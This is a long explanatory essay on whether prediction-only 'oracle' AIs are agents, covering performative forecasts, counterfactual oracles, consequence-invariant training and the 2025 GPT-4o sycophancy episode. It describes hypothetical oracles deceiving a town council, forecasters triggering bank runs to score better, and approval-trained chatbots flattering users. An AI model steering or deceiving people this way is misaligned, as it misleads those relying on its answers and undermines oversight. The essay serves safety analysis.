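The main reply came from Matt MacDermott (mattmacdermott), who co-wrote the paper. He said its arguments represented Bengio's views more than his own. He thought that whether a model is an agent depends on how people train it, not on how they use it. Someone objected that the scaffolding around a model matters too. He was happy to say "create" instead of "train", but maintained that agency depends on what the system tries to do rather than on what people do in response to its outputs.

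MacDermott took the original comment to mean something close to the equivalence claim, which he thought was clearly false. What is worrying about a powerful agent, he wrote, is that its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, "even if you try to prevent those outcomes". If you plan to resist, the agent has to change its output to get round you. An oracle's outputs come from a criterion, something like truth, that is independent of what you are going to do. If you respond differently, you get a different outcome, and the oracle does nothing to bring back the old one. (He assumed that the developers had succeeded in building the oracle to specification, and he set aside self-fulfilling prophecies in a footnote.)

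Raymond D liked the general direction of the paper but thought it drew the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. Bengio and colleagues had contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. Raymond D pointed out that it would be easy to train a classifier that rates chess moves by quality. Someone could then turn it into a chess player without changing the model, just by labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

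That seems to be a serious problem for MacDermott, since the same program is an agent or not depending on what people call its output. But two programs can differ in a way that doesn't depend on that label. Suppose a father wants to lose to his six-year-old daughter, and he tells the program that he'll play whichever move it rates worst. A program that rates moves by quality gives the same ratings as before, and he loses. A program that selects its ratings to win games reverses them, and he wins. The two programs might have agreed about every position until he explained his plan.

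### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott had already co-written a more formal version of this idea. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

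Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise it's in the left-hand one. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and it goes where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

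and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. So it should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that it's usually on the left, and the mouse learns about this, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that changes direction in these cases is going right because of the cheese.

To count as an agent, the mouse has to know about the change or have a chance to learn about it. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would probably have made a different thermostat if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems that developers train by reinforcement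 learning, which means rewarding whatever gets good results. The training adapts, but the finished policy is frozen.

The first question to ask about an oracle is therefore whether the finished oracle would answer differently if it learned that people were going to use its answers differently. A language model might do so without any further training, because it can respond to what people tell it in a conversation. The second question is whether training would have produced a different oracle if the answers had led to different results. Consequence-invariant training, which never rewards an oracle for the effects of its deployed answers, is meant to ensure that it would not.

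*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the test. Applying it formally requires a causal diagram with extra "mechanism" variables, which represent how each ordinary variable responds to the others. Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Essentially the same situation can be drawn with or without these variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two diagrams. The algorithm is also theoretical, and no one can run it on a real system. These are good reasons not to rely on it, but it is still useful to ask what an imaginary oracle would do if its actions had different effects.

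### Three oracles and a traffic jam

Suppose a town council wants to shorten people's commutes and is considering two plans. Plan A would permanently close the high street to cars. It would take 10 minutes off the average commute, but the shopkeepers hate it, and the council would adopt it with a probability of only 0.3. Plan B would retime the traffic lights. It would save 6 minutes, and the council would adopt it with probability 0.9. The council could consult any of three oracles:

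- A **truth oracle**, which its developers score only on whether its answers are correct. The council asks how much each plan would save if adopted, and the oracle answers 10 minutes and 6 minutes.
- A **planning oracle**, which uses Arbital's formula and picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(plan), people obey], where U is now the number of minutes saved. It compares 10 with 6 and recommends plan A.
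- An **outcome oracle**, which picks the plan with the highest E[U | do(plan)]. This includes the chance that the council will say no. Plan A is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes and plan B is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it recommends plan B.

Plan B seems like sensible, modest advice, and a council might well prefer the outcome oracle. But the outcome oracle can also vary how it describes a plan. Suppose that falsely calling plan A a "six-week trial" raises the probability of adoption to 0.8. Plan A is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes, more than plan B, so the outcome oracle recommends plan A and misleads the council. The planning oracle's formula gives it no reason to do this, because it already assumes that the council will say yes.

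By the outcome oracle's measure, the council is better off deceived, since it can expect to save 8 minutes instead of 5.4. But that measure counts only the minutes saved. The shops may lose their customers, and the councillors would have discussed that if they had known the closure was permanent.

The table applies the test of Kenton and colleagues to each oracle. It shows what the oracle says when one fact changes and the oracle knows about the change, assuming it can use only honest descriptions.

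| Situation | Truth oracle | Planning oracle | Outcome oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | A saves 10, B saves 6 | A | B |
| Shopkeepers come round, and the chance of adopting A rises to 0.7 | A saves 10, B saves 6 | A | A |
| A would save only 5 minutes | A saves 5, B saves 6 | B | B |

Only the outcome oracle changes its answer when the chance of adoption changes, switching to plan A once that chance passes 54%. The planning oracle changes its answer when the plan itself would have a different effect. So it passes the test if its action is closing the street, and fails if its action is printing a recommendation. The test can't determine which of these is its action, which is what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about. But it shows that the planning oracle isn't adjusting its advice to influence what the council does, which was MacDermott's concern.

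The planning oracle is also very similar to the truth oracle. If the council asks the truth oracle which plan would save the most time if adopted, the true answer is plan A. The aim of saving time is built into the planning oracle, while the truth oracle gets that aim from the question.

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether a tool is supposed to consider the hypothetical situation in which humans carry out an action or the one in which the program outputs it. The commenter also wondered whether the tool would draw conclusions about the world from the fact that humans eventually carried out the action.

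That last possibility can change the advice. Suppose there's a 20% chance that the water company will have to dig up the high street anyway. If it does, the council would adopt plan A with probability 0.9, since the plan would do the shops no extra harm, but it would save no time because the street would be closed regardless. If it doesn't, the council would adopt the plan with probability 0.15, and the plan would save 12.5 minutes. The overall figures are the same as before, a 0.3 chance of adoption and an average saving of 10 minutes. But if you hear that the council has adopted plan A, there's now a 60% chance that the street was going to be closed anyway, and the expected saving is only 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 minutes.

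A planning oracle that treats the council's obedience as evidence about the world compares 5 with 6 and recommends plan B. One that assumes the council adopts the plan, whatever the council's reasons, compares 10 with 6 and recommends plan A. (For the outcome oracle, the value of plan A falls from 3 minutes to 1.5, because the council is most likely to adopt it when it's useless.) The two planning oracles give opposite advice, though neither is trying to influence the council.

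### When the facts depend on the user

MacDermott said that an oracle's criterion is independent of what the user will do with its answers. However, the truth often depends on what the user will do. A forecast may have to change when the user's plans change, which can make a truthful oracle look like an agent.

For example, a café owner asks an oracle how many sandwiches she'll have left at closing time. She would have 10, but she mentions that she'll take four to her neighbors as soon as she reads the answer, so the correct answer is 6. Her reaction affects the oracle's answer only because it changes how many sandwiches will be left. She would take the four whatever number she read, so the oracle couldn't have chosen the number to make her do it.

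Now suppose she also uses tonight's number to decide how many sandwiches to make tomorrow. The higher the number, the fewer she'll make. An oracle that aims to reduce waste might say 15 so that she makes fewer. A truthful oracle still says 6, because tomorrow's sandwiches have no effect on tonight's leftovers.

You could tell the two oracles apart without counting the sandwiches by changing what her reaction would lead to while keeping tonight's facts the same. Suppose a homeless shelter offers to collect all her leftovers from tomorrow onwards, so that nothing will go to waste. The truthful oracle still says 6, but the other oracle's answer drops from 15 because exaggerating would no longer reduce waste.

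An answer depends on the user's reaction if a different reaction would make a different answer true. The oracle chose the answer to produce a reaction if it would have answered differently had that reaction led to something else, even with the truth unchanged. An answer can depend on the user's reaction without being chosen to produce it. Both can also be true, for example when the oracle chooses among several true statements by their effects.

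Kenton and colleagues suggest using their test to find out whether a system is trying to influence a particular variable. This suits the café example, because an oracle could be goal-directed about one thing and not about another. If the developers had scored the oracle differently, training would have produced a different oracle, so the oracle together with its training might count as an agent that aims at a high score, but it doesn't follow that it has any aims about tomorrow's sandwiches.

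Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. He may be right, but a goal of finding the most useful next calculation isn't a goal of changing what the café owner does. The harder question is whether developers can give an AI the first goal without the second. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that only outputs probabilities and can't choose what to think about next based on the likely results. It thinks so badly that it is safe but useless, "much like a rock".

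The café owner's question has one correct answer because the number of leftovers tonight doesn't depend on which number she reads. If she had time to make more sandwiches, a forecast could be partly self-fulfilling, and more than one answer might be correct. *Oracle paper* describes a "counterfactual" oracle that answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. This removes the opportunity to steer the reader, but makes its answers somewhat less accurate. The café owner takes sandwiches to her neighbors only after reading the answer, so the counterfactual oracle would tell her 10, and she would have 6 left.

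### "What code should I run?"

Near the end of the LessWrong exchange, a commenter accepted that an oracle is probably fine if its answers affect the world only through some random process. But people want to use the answers in obvious ways. They will ask what code to put into a robot, and then use that code. Could an oracle trained only on truth still exert "optimization pressure" on the world when people use it like that?

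An oracle's answer could determine much of what happens even if the oracle doesn't choose it for its effects. Suppose someone asks which of a billion programs would make a robot clear the most rubble in an hour. The true answer names the best program. The oracle would give the same answer even if the person were going to throw it away, so it isn't choosing the answer to influence what the person does. But when the person runs the program, the robot does what only one program in a billion could have made it do. The answer selects one program from a billion, which is about 30 bits of selection, whereas an answer to whether a certain program was better than the person's current one would provide only one bit.

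An oracle is meant to give true answers, but when someone asks which program would work best, a true answer has to rank programs by their effects. If the person wants to clear rubble and forgets to mention that there may be survivors under it, the best program may not take care to avoid them. "What code should I run?" is even riskier because it leaves out the code's purpose, so the oracle has to fill it in.

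A counterfactual oracle wouldn't help here. The program that clears the most rubble is the same one whether or not anybody reads the answer.

An oracle may also have to choose between true answers. If 1,000 programs tie for first place, any of them is a correct answer, so the oracle needs some other basis for choosing. Raymond D raised a similar problem, which is that several models of the world might fit all the data and each give consistent answers to every question, and nobody could check whether a superintelligent system was choosing between them. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes also treat the possibility that an oracle's answers manipulate the world as a major concern. Breaking ties at random avoids the problem, but an oracle that breaks them according to what will happen afterwards is an agent, even though it never gives an incorrect answer. MacDermott's reply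 therefore works only if the oracle also picks between equally true answers independently of their effects.

A true answer can also include instructions to build an agent, as in the grain-harvesting example. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the same point about the question "How can cancer be cured?", and *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect such answers, which is that the best plan makes the best use of the user's resources, including the AI itself. Bengio also intends to build agents from his predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the non-agentic predictor could be used to construct an agent, and that the same kind of mathematics would provide guarantees for that agent's training.

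MacDermott agreed that people could get agency out of an oracle, either by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop or by asking it for plans. He thought the feedback loop could easily become dangerous but that asking for plans was much less worrying. His opponent in the debate thought this was plausible but not certain.

One reason to agree with MacDermott is that a written plan can't respond to resistance. If the council changes its mind halfway through closing the high street, the plan won't change to get the street closed another way. But this is reassuring only when people carry out the plan themselves. The robot's code might include instructions for getting around obstacles, and the robot would then keep finding ways around them, including people trying to stop it.

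## What changes when an oracle is trained on the results of its answers

MacDermott's case for oracles depended on their answers being determined by truth, a standard that is independent of what readers will do. Self-fulfilling prophecies, which he mentioned only in a footnote, become more important when developers train an oracle by comparing its answers with what happened next, because people who read the answers may have affected what happened.

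A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts, because people act on it. Jobst Heitzig notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that economists have argued about such predictions since at least 1928.

One performative prediction doesn't give anyone an incentive. If a newspaper wrongly reports a petrol shortage, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and cause a real one, without anyone at the newspaper wanting it. But suppose the editor gives more work to reporters whose stories come true. Reporters who invent shortages will do well, and after a few years the paper may employ a lot of them. This can happen without any planning, as long as readers act on the stories and the editor assigns new ones based on which earlier ones came true. Training an oracle on the results of its answers can likewise favour answers that come true because people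 act on them.

### One company, one correct forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small version of this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the public does see one, investors and customers react to it, and the company's profit becomes

0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast profit)

Take the company that would have made 6. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast was too low. If the oracle learns from this and says 7.8 next time, the company makes 8.88. A forecast of 8.88 leads to a profit of about 9.53. The forecasts go on chasing the profits upwards, by smaller and smaller steps, until they reach the number p for which

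p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p

which is 10.5. This is the self-consistent answer, the one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted.

An oracle that learned from its published forecasts would therefore end up saying 10.5, and the company would make 4.5 more than if the oracle had published no forecast. That effect is large, but the oracle can't choose between outcomes, because 10.5 is the only forecast that comes true. Training would also lead to the self-consistent forecast if publicity hurt the company.

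### Several forecasts that would come true

Things are different when more than one forecast would come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

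p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those three forecasts is self-consistent.

Suppose the newspaper scores its AI by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. This is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that if forecasts can't affect the outcome, a forecaster does best on average by reporting what they really believe. Here the forecasts do affect the outcome, and the formula gives these results:

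| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This slightly overstates the danger but makes a run very likely, whereas an honest forecast of 10% would probably not have caused one. The AI need not want to harm the bank, because a nearly certain run is simply easier to predict than a possible one.

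Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. Under any such rule, the best-scoring forecast in some situations isn't self-consistent, even if only one self-consistent forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one, but when there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can always bring the best-scoring forecast that close to a self-consistent one.

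A developer can also train an oracle by taking each outcome as given and nudging the next forecast towards it, as in the example that went from 6 to 10.5, instead of having it pick the forecast with the best expected score. If the newspaper's AI starts at 50%, the true probability is 47.6%, so its forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true probability is 71.8%, so its forecast drifts up to 90%. Whether a bank run becomes likely then depends on where the AI happened to start, but the training doesn't favour a run for being easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI trained like this could be safer for that reason.

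So training on results only sometimes rewards steering. It does when whole answers, or whole models, are compared by the scores they earned in the world. If a company tried out two AIs at hundreds of similar banks, one that said 10% and one that said 100%, it would keep the second, because its average error would be about 0.054 and the first's about 0.09. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, that AI together with the company's selection process would count as an agent, even if the AI only ever prints "100%".

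*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways this could happen without anyone intending it. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers might train a population of models and keep the best performers, or competition between firms might have the same effect. A model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts couldn't have affected the outcomes, might infer after release that they now can.

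### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which they score only on answers that nobody reads. Each time someone asks a question, there's a small chance of an "erasure", in which the answer goes to an automatic system instead of the person. The system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people see the answer and the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the company above, it would predict a profit of 6.

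They trained a small neural network this way on the 26 companies. Its error went to zero in the unread cases but not in the read ones, because a published forecast of 6 still produced a profit of 7.8. According to their formula, a perfectly trained network's published forecasts would be too low by 30% of the profit each company would have made without a forecast. This error would range from zero for the weakest company to 7.5 for the strongest.

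This is a problem for investors, who want to know what the company will really make, but it is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant of the design, points out that when people ask about future risks, they want self-negating predictions. Suppose a pump has a 90% chance of failing, and the engineers will replace it if they see a forecast above 50%. No forecast is self-consistent, since any forecast above 50% cuts the chance to 1% and any other leaves it at 90%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 90%, so the engineers replace the pump, and the forecast is useful even though it turns out to be wrong.

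The design limits what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to determine the right answer after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody later tests the treatment without having seen the forecast. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast may account for the second answer's effects.

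Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would be so disciplined. Users will want answers to all their questions, so after an erasure they'll ask again, perhaps in different words. A visible answer will then have influenced the outcome used to score the hidden one, so training again rewards self-fulfilling forecasts.

The problem can also come back if two developers each have a counterfactual oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but not the effect of the other's. In the earlier example of the company that would have made 6, suppose the public reacts to either forecast in the same way. If the first oracle forecasts 6, the second should forecast 7.8, and then the first should forecast 8.88. The only pair of forecasts that neither oracle would need to revise is 10.5 and 10.5, which is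 the answer the erasures were meant to prevent.

### A founder with three honest answers

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that even an AI that only predicts might effectively get to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. Heitzig's example of this is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance of success is 40%. But 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle announced them. (The 80% is precarious, because a forecast slightly above or below it sets off a drift away from it.)

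All three answers are honest. Whichever one the oracle gives, it is making a decision about the founder's world with no grounds for it in her question. This worries Heitzig more than the influence does, because a capable system could skew its rule for choosing between answers towards outcomes it favours, such as worlds that are easy to predict.

A counterfactual oracle would have no such choice and would say 40%. Heitzig objects that 40% is the chance of success if nobody reads the answer, and the founder knew when she asked that she would read it. In his example, the chance falls to 31% once she and her investors have read "40%". He has a point about the founder, but the engineers with the failing pump did want to know what would happen if nobody warned them.

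His own proposal is that the oracle answer with a set of probabilities instead of one. If people settle on any part of the set and act as if that had been the answer, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every probability in the set must be one that could result in this way. Several sets may qualify, but one of them always lies inside all the others, and the oracle has to report that one, so it has no choice about what to answer.

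To find the set, the oracle starts with what would happen if it said nothing, which is 40%. Announcing 40% would lead to 31%, so 31% also goes into the set. Announcing 31% would lead to 23%, and announcing both together would lead to 27%. The oracle repeats this until no new values appear. The founder's set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the process starts at 40% and only moves down. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that includes every self-consistent answer, which gives a range from 10% to 90%.

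His formulas also give the startup's outcome after each answer. He assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 40%.

| What the oracle says | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 40%, the counterfactual answer | 31% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| The smallest set, with values from 10% to 40% | 22% |
| The even-handed range, from 10% to 90% | 41% |

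The smallest set takes the choice away from the oracle, but it leaves the founder much worse off than no answer would. She would surely rather hear 90%, which is just as honest. But an oracle that said 90% because that was best for her would be choosing its answer for its effects, as an agent would, which Heitzig's rule is meant to prevent.

Someone still has to choose between the two rules. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision, but people make it in advance and can inspect it. A more serious difficulty is that the set depends on the oracle's estimates of how people would react to many answers it never gives. Only the estimate for the answer it does give can be checked against the outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the others. An oracle aiming for a particular result could presumably bias those estimates and still follow the rule exactly.

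### Training that never sees the results

Bengio and colleagues try to keep an oracle from developing a preference for particular results by making its training consequence-invariant. They fix the data before training begins and choose between versions of the predictor using only measurements based on those data. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for causing them. If a published forecast set off a bank run, the run could appear as an event in the data for a later predictor, but it wouldn't count in favor of the predictor that made the forecast.

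The predictor still gets questions like the founder's, which have several self-consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to the predictor's scaffold, which has to follow written criteria that people can audit. One criterion they suggest is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, that would presumably mean publishing 10%.

The scaffold's criteria for choosing an answer matter a lot. Bengio and colleagues say that when no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. For the pump, that is a forecast of exactly 50%, which is 40 points too low but closer than any forecast that would make the engineers act. They would leave the pump alone, and it would very likely fail. A scaffold that ranked answers by harm first would give the warning.

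Bengio and colleagues formally define training as consequence-invariant if it would go the same way after swapping futures that looked equally likely beforehand. One of their examples is a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line at a time. If a predictor gives a step to the right any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the counter towards +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it's to the right. A predictor that treated left and right alike couldn't do this, because its influence on one side of zero would have to mirror its influence on the other. It could still steer the counter towards zero, a limitation that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also require the symmetry only of the training, because an untrained predictor will make lopsided errors and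 almost certainly lack it.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

The absence of a reward for steering doesn't prove that training won't produce a predictor that steers anyway. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with a safety filter in place, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

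probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All possible predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by how well they do on the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

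Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harms require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, an AI gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the predictor to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each user as safe. If each misjudgment has an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a model's errors often have a common cause. For example, a single false belief about depression could produce thousands of those misjudgments.

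They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors, but this is a plausibility argument. The theorem assumes that C_bad exists, and given that assumption, the proof is a few lines of algebra. Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Researchers can refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding dangerous predictors, but failing to find any doesn't establish the claim. The wider argument also assumes that nobody has slanted the data, and that the safety filter would be adequate if the predictor were perfectly honest. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several predictors interacting.

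The theorem doesn't cover agents that people build around the predictor either. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build them, and describe a system in which the scaffold gets proposals from an untrusted agent and uses the predictor to check them for danger. That system may be an agent even though the predictor isn't. The theorem is evidence against the component claim for this kind of oracle, but it doesn't address the pair claim.

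### Does every predictor want an easier world?

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind are less optimistic. In *From AGI to ASI*, they grant that intelligence can in theory be separated from agency, but say that an oracle which interacts with a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text. They say that even if its only goal is to minimize its future prediction error, it has an implicit incentive to control events so that they match its predictions, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

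The second incentive requires an oracle that optimizes its score across more than one question. An oracle that optimizes its average over the year might encourage people to ask about sunrise times rather than share prices. Rubi and Johannes describe a "myopic" oracle that considers each prediction in isolation, which would have no incentive to do this. It could still announce the bank run, since that improves its score on the current question.

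Genewein and colleagues are right about an oracle whose goal is to minimize its future prediction error. The newspaper's AI had that goal and could best achieve it by starting a run. But Bengio and colleagues don't set out to give their predictor such a goal. They train it to fit existing data, which it can't change. The disagreement is about what a system trained this way will do once its answers affect events.

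The training data alone can't determine whether an oracle will always report what the evidence supports or try to make its errors small by any available means, because both kinds of predictor give the same answers about the past. Rubi and Johannes thought that an oracle blind to all the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to make it more likely. To make it more likely, Bengio and colleagues have since suggested setting up small, harmless situations where a forecast influences its own outcome and including the results in the data, so that the predictor learns to treat its published answer as one more cause in the world. That seems sensible, but their paper doesn't report any experiments on it, and whether it would work in a very capable system is an open question.

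### Training on approval

Most people know AI through chatbots, which developers train very differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a chatbot's replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the second model rates highly. The score depends on how people reacted to answers, so the training selects answers for their effect on people. Bengio and colleagues single out this method for that reason.

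One of the best-known failures of this kind began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

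OpenAI blamed several changes that had combined badly. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and its other tests had good results, so it released the update.

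OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such feedback can measure approval but not later results. Someone who asks whether to confront their boss tonight can give the reply a thumbs-up before the confrontation. That rating rewards advice that feels good to read, and it doesn't change if the person loses their job the next day. Training an oracle on how things turned out a month later would push it to give better advice, but also to make people follow that advice and to prefer whatever future scored well.

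Training a model on users' approval can make it sycophantic even if nobody asks for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies that a model gives before this training. Suppose, for example, that 30% of a model's replies agree with a user's mistake, and that users approve of 80% of those replies but only 60% of the replies that correct the mistake. If the developers train the model to produce more replies like the approved ones, the share that agree with the mistake rises to 36% after one round, 43% after two and just over 50% after three, even though users approve of most corrections.

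*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out a user's biases and reflecting them back. *Position* (2026) describes conversations in which people who were losing touch with reality treated a chatbot's ordinary supportive remarks as part of the evidence that they were right.

A sycophantic chatbot might have a habit of agreeing, or it might work out what each person will approve of and say that. To find out which, you could tell it that you give a thumbs-up only to replies that find a mistake in your work. A chatbot with the habit would keep agreeing, while one that aims for approval would start reporting mistakes, including some that aren't there. Training on approval could have produced either chatbot, but only the second meets premise 4, that the oracle chooses its answers by their modeled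 effects.

Some developers now avoid relying heavily on user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a team that built models to predict whether users of its public chatbots would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions mostly agreed with the team's main measure of quality, but they were easy to exploit. Users often skipped rating a clarifying question and rated the final answer instead, so the thumbs-up model scored long replies above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they were saying thank you and good night, so the model gave flattery higher scores. And because some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different mix of ratings, a model could predict ratings well by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of evaluating the reply.

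After an experiment failed, the team stopped training chatbots directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies. Ranking applies much weaker pressure. Picking the best of eight candidates, for example, is at most 3 bits of selection, and the winner is a reply the chatbot could already produce. But ranking still favors replies for the reaction they'll get, and if the chatbot is then trained on the winners, the effect can build up from one round to the next.

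## Whether the goals still come from the human

Developers don't decide what people ask an oracle, however they train it. Jackson Greathouse Fall already wanted to turn $100 into as much money as possible when he asked GPT-4 for help. If he had wanted to give the $100 away, GPT-4 would presumably have helped him with that instead. So a defender of oracles can accept that training shapes the answers and that people carry them out, and still say that the human is in charge because the goals are the human's.

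The argument for this reply goes roughly as follows:

- The person chooses the question.
- The answer supplies only the means to what the person asked for.
- Means bring no ends of their own.

One reply is that all the goals come from the person, so the person is the agent and the oracle is an instrument, like a map. If this is right, a person with a goal and an oracle with a plan may still make up an agent together, but the oracle itself would not become an agent.

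### Four parts of an agent

In July 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas published *Decomposing Agency* on Cotton-Barratt's blog, *Strange Cities*. They divide an agent into four parts, using the example of someone making tea: goals (a cup of tea), implementation capacity (hands and legs), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is) and planning capacity (working out that they need to go downstairs and put the kettle on). A human usually has all four, but different people or machines can supply them.

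The five-step loop puts the goal inside step 4, where the agent scores its options. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas take it out, so that one party can say what counts as a good result and another can look for a way to get it. They describe several ways of dividing the work:

| Arrangement | The person supplies | The other party supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, situational awareness, implementation | Planning | A coach, or ChatGPT suggesting what to do |
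| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation | Situational awareness, planning | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home |
| Agentic tool | Goals and the wider picture | Implementation, with some planning and local knowledge | Someone hired to build a website |
| Autonomous agent | Goals | Everything else | A doctor treating a patient in a coma |

Their term "planning oracle" is narrower than Arbital's, which also covers planning advisors. GPT-4 was a planning advisor to Fall, who told it how much cash was left and did the buying. ChatGPT came closer to being a planning oracle in their sense once a week, when it did its own research for Nathan Smith's $100 portfolio.

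The goals come from the person in all four arrangements, even when the person is unconscious. But the doctor treating the coma patient is still an agent. So a defender who claims the oracle is a mere instrument must show that it has no goals besides the one the person gives it.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think this is possible in principle. They treat planning capacity as a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action that would help achieve the goal. People can plan for goals they don't have. For example, a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into the house and then buy a better lock.

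But the homeowner has other goals and thinks about burglary to serve them. The example shows that someone can make a good plan without sharing its goal, which is most of what the defender needs, but not that a strong planner could have no goals at all.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas similarly worry that an AI planner might have ulterior motives, which are other goals that might distort its advice. People look out for these in human advisers. Developers may give the planner such a motive deliberately, or it may be hard to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally making it goal-directed. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas worry much less about ordinary biases, such as those of a friend who would never suggest breaking the law. That friend gives you a narrower choice of plans, but isn't using you to get anything.

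### What a request leaves out

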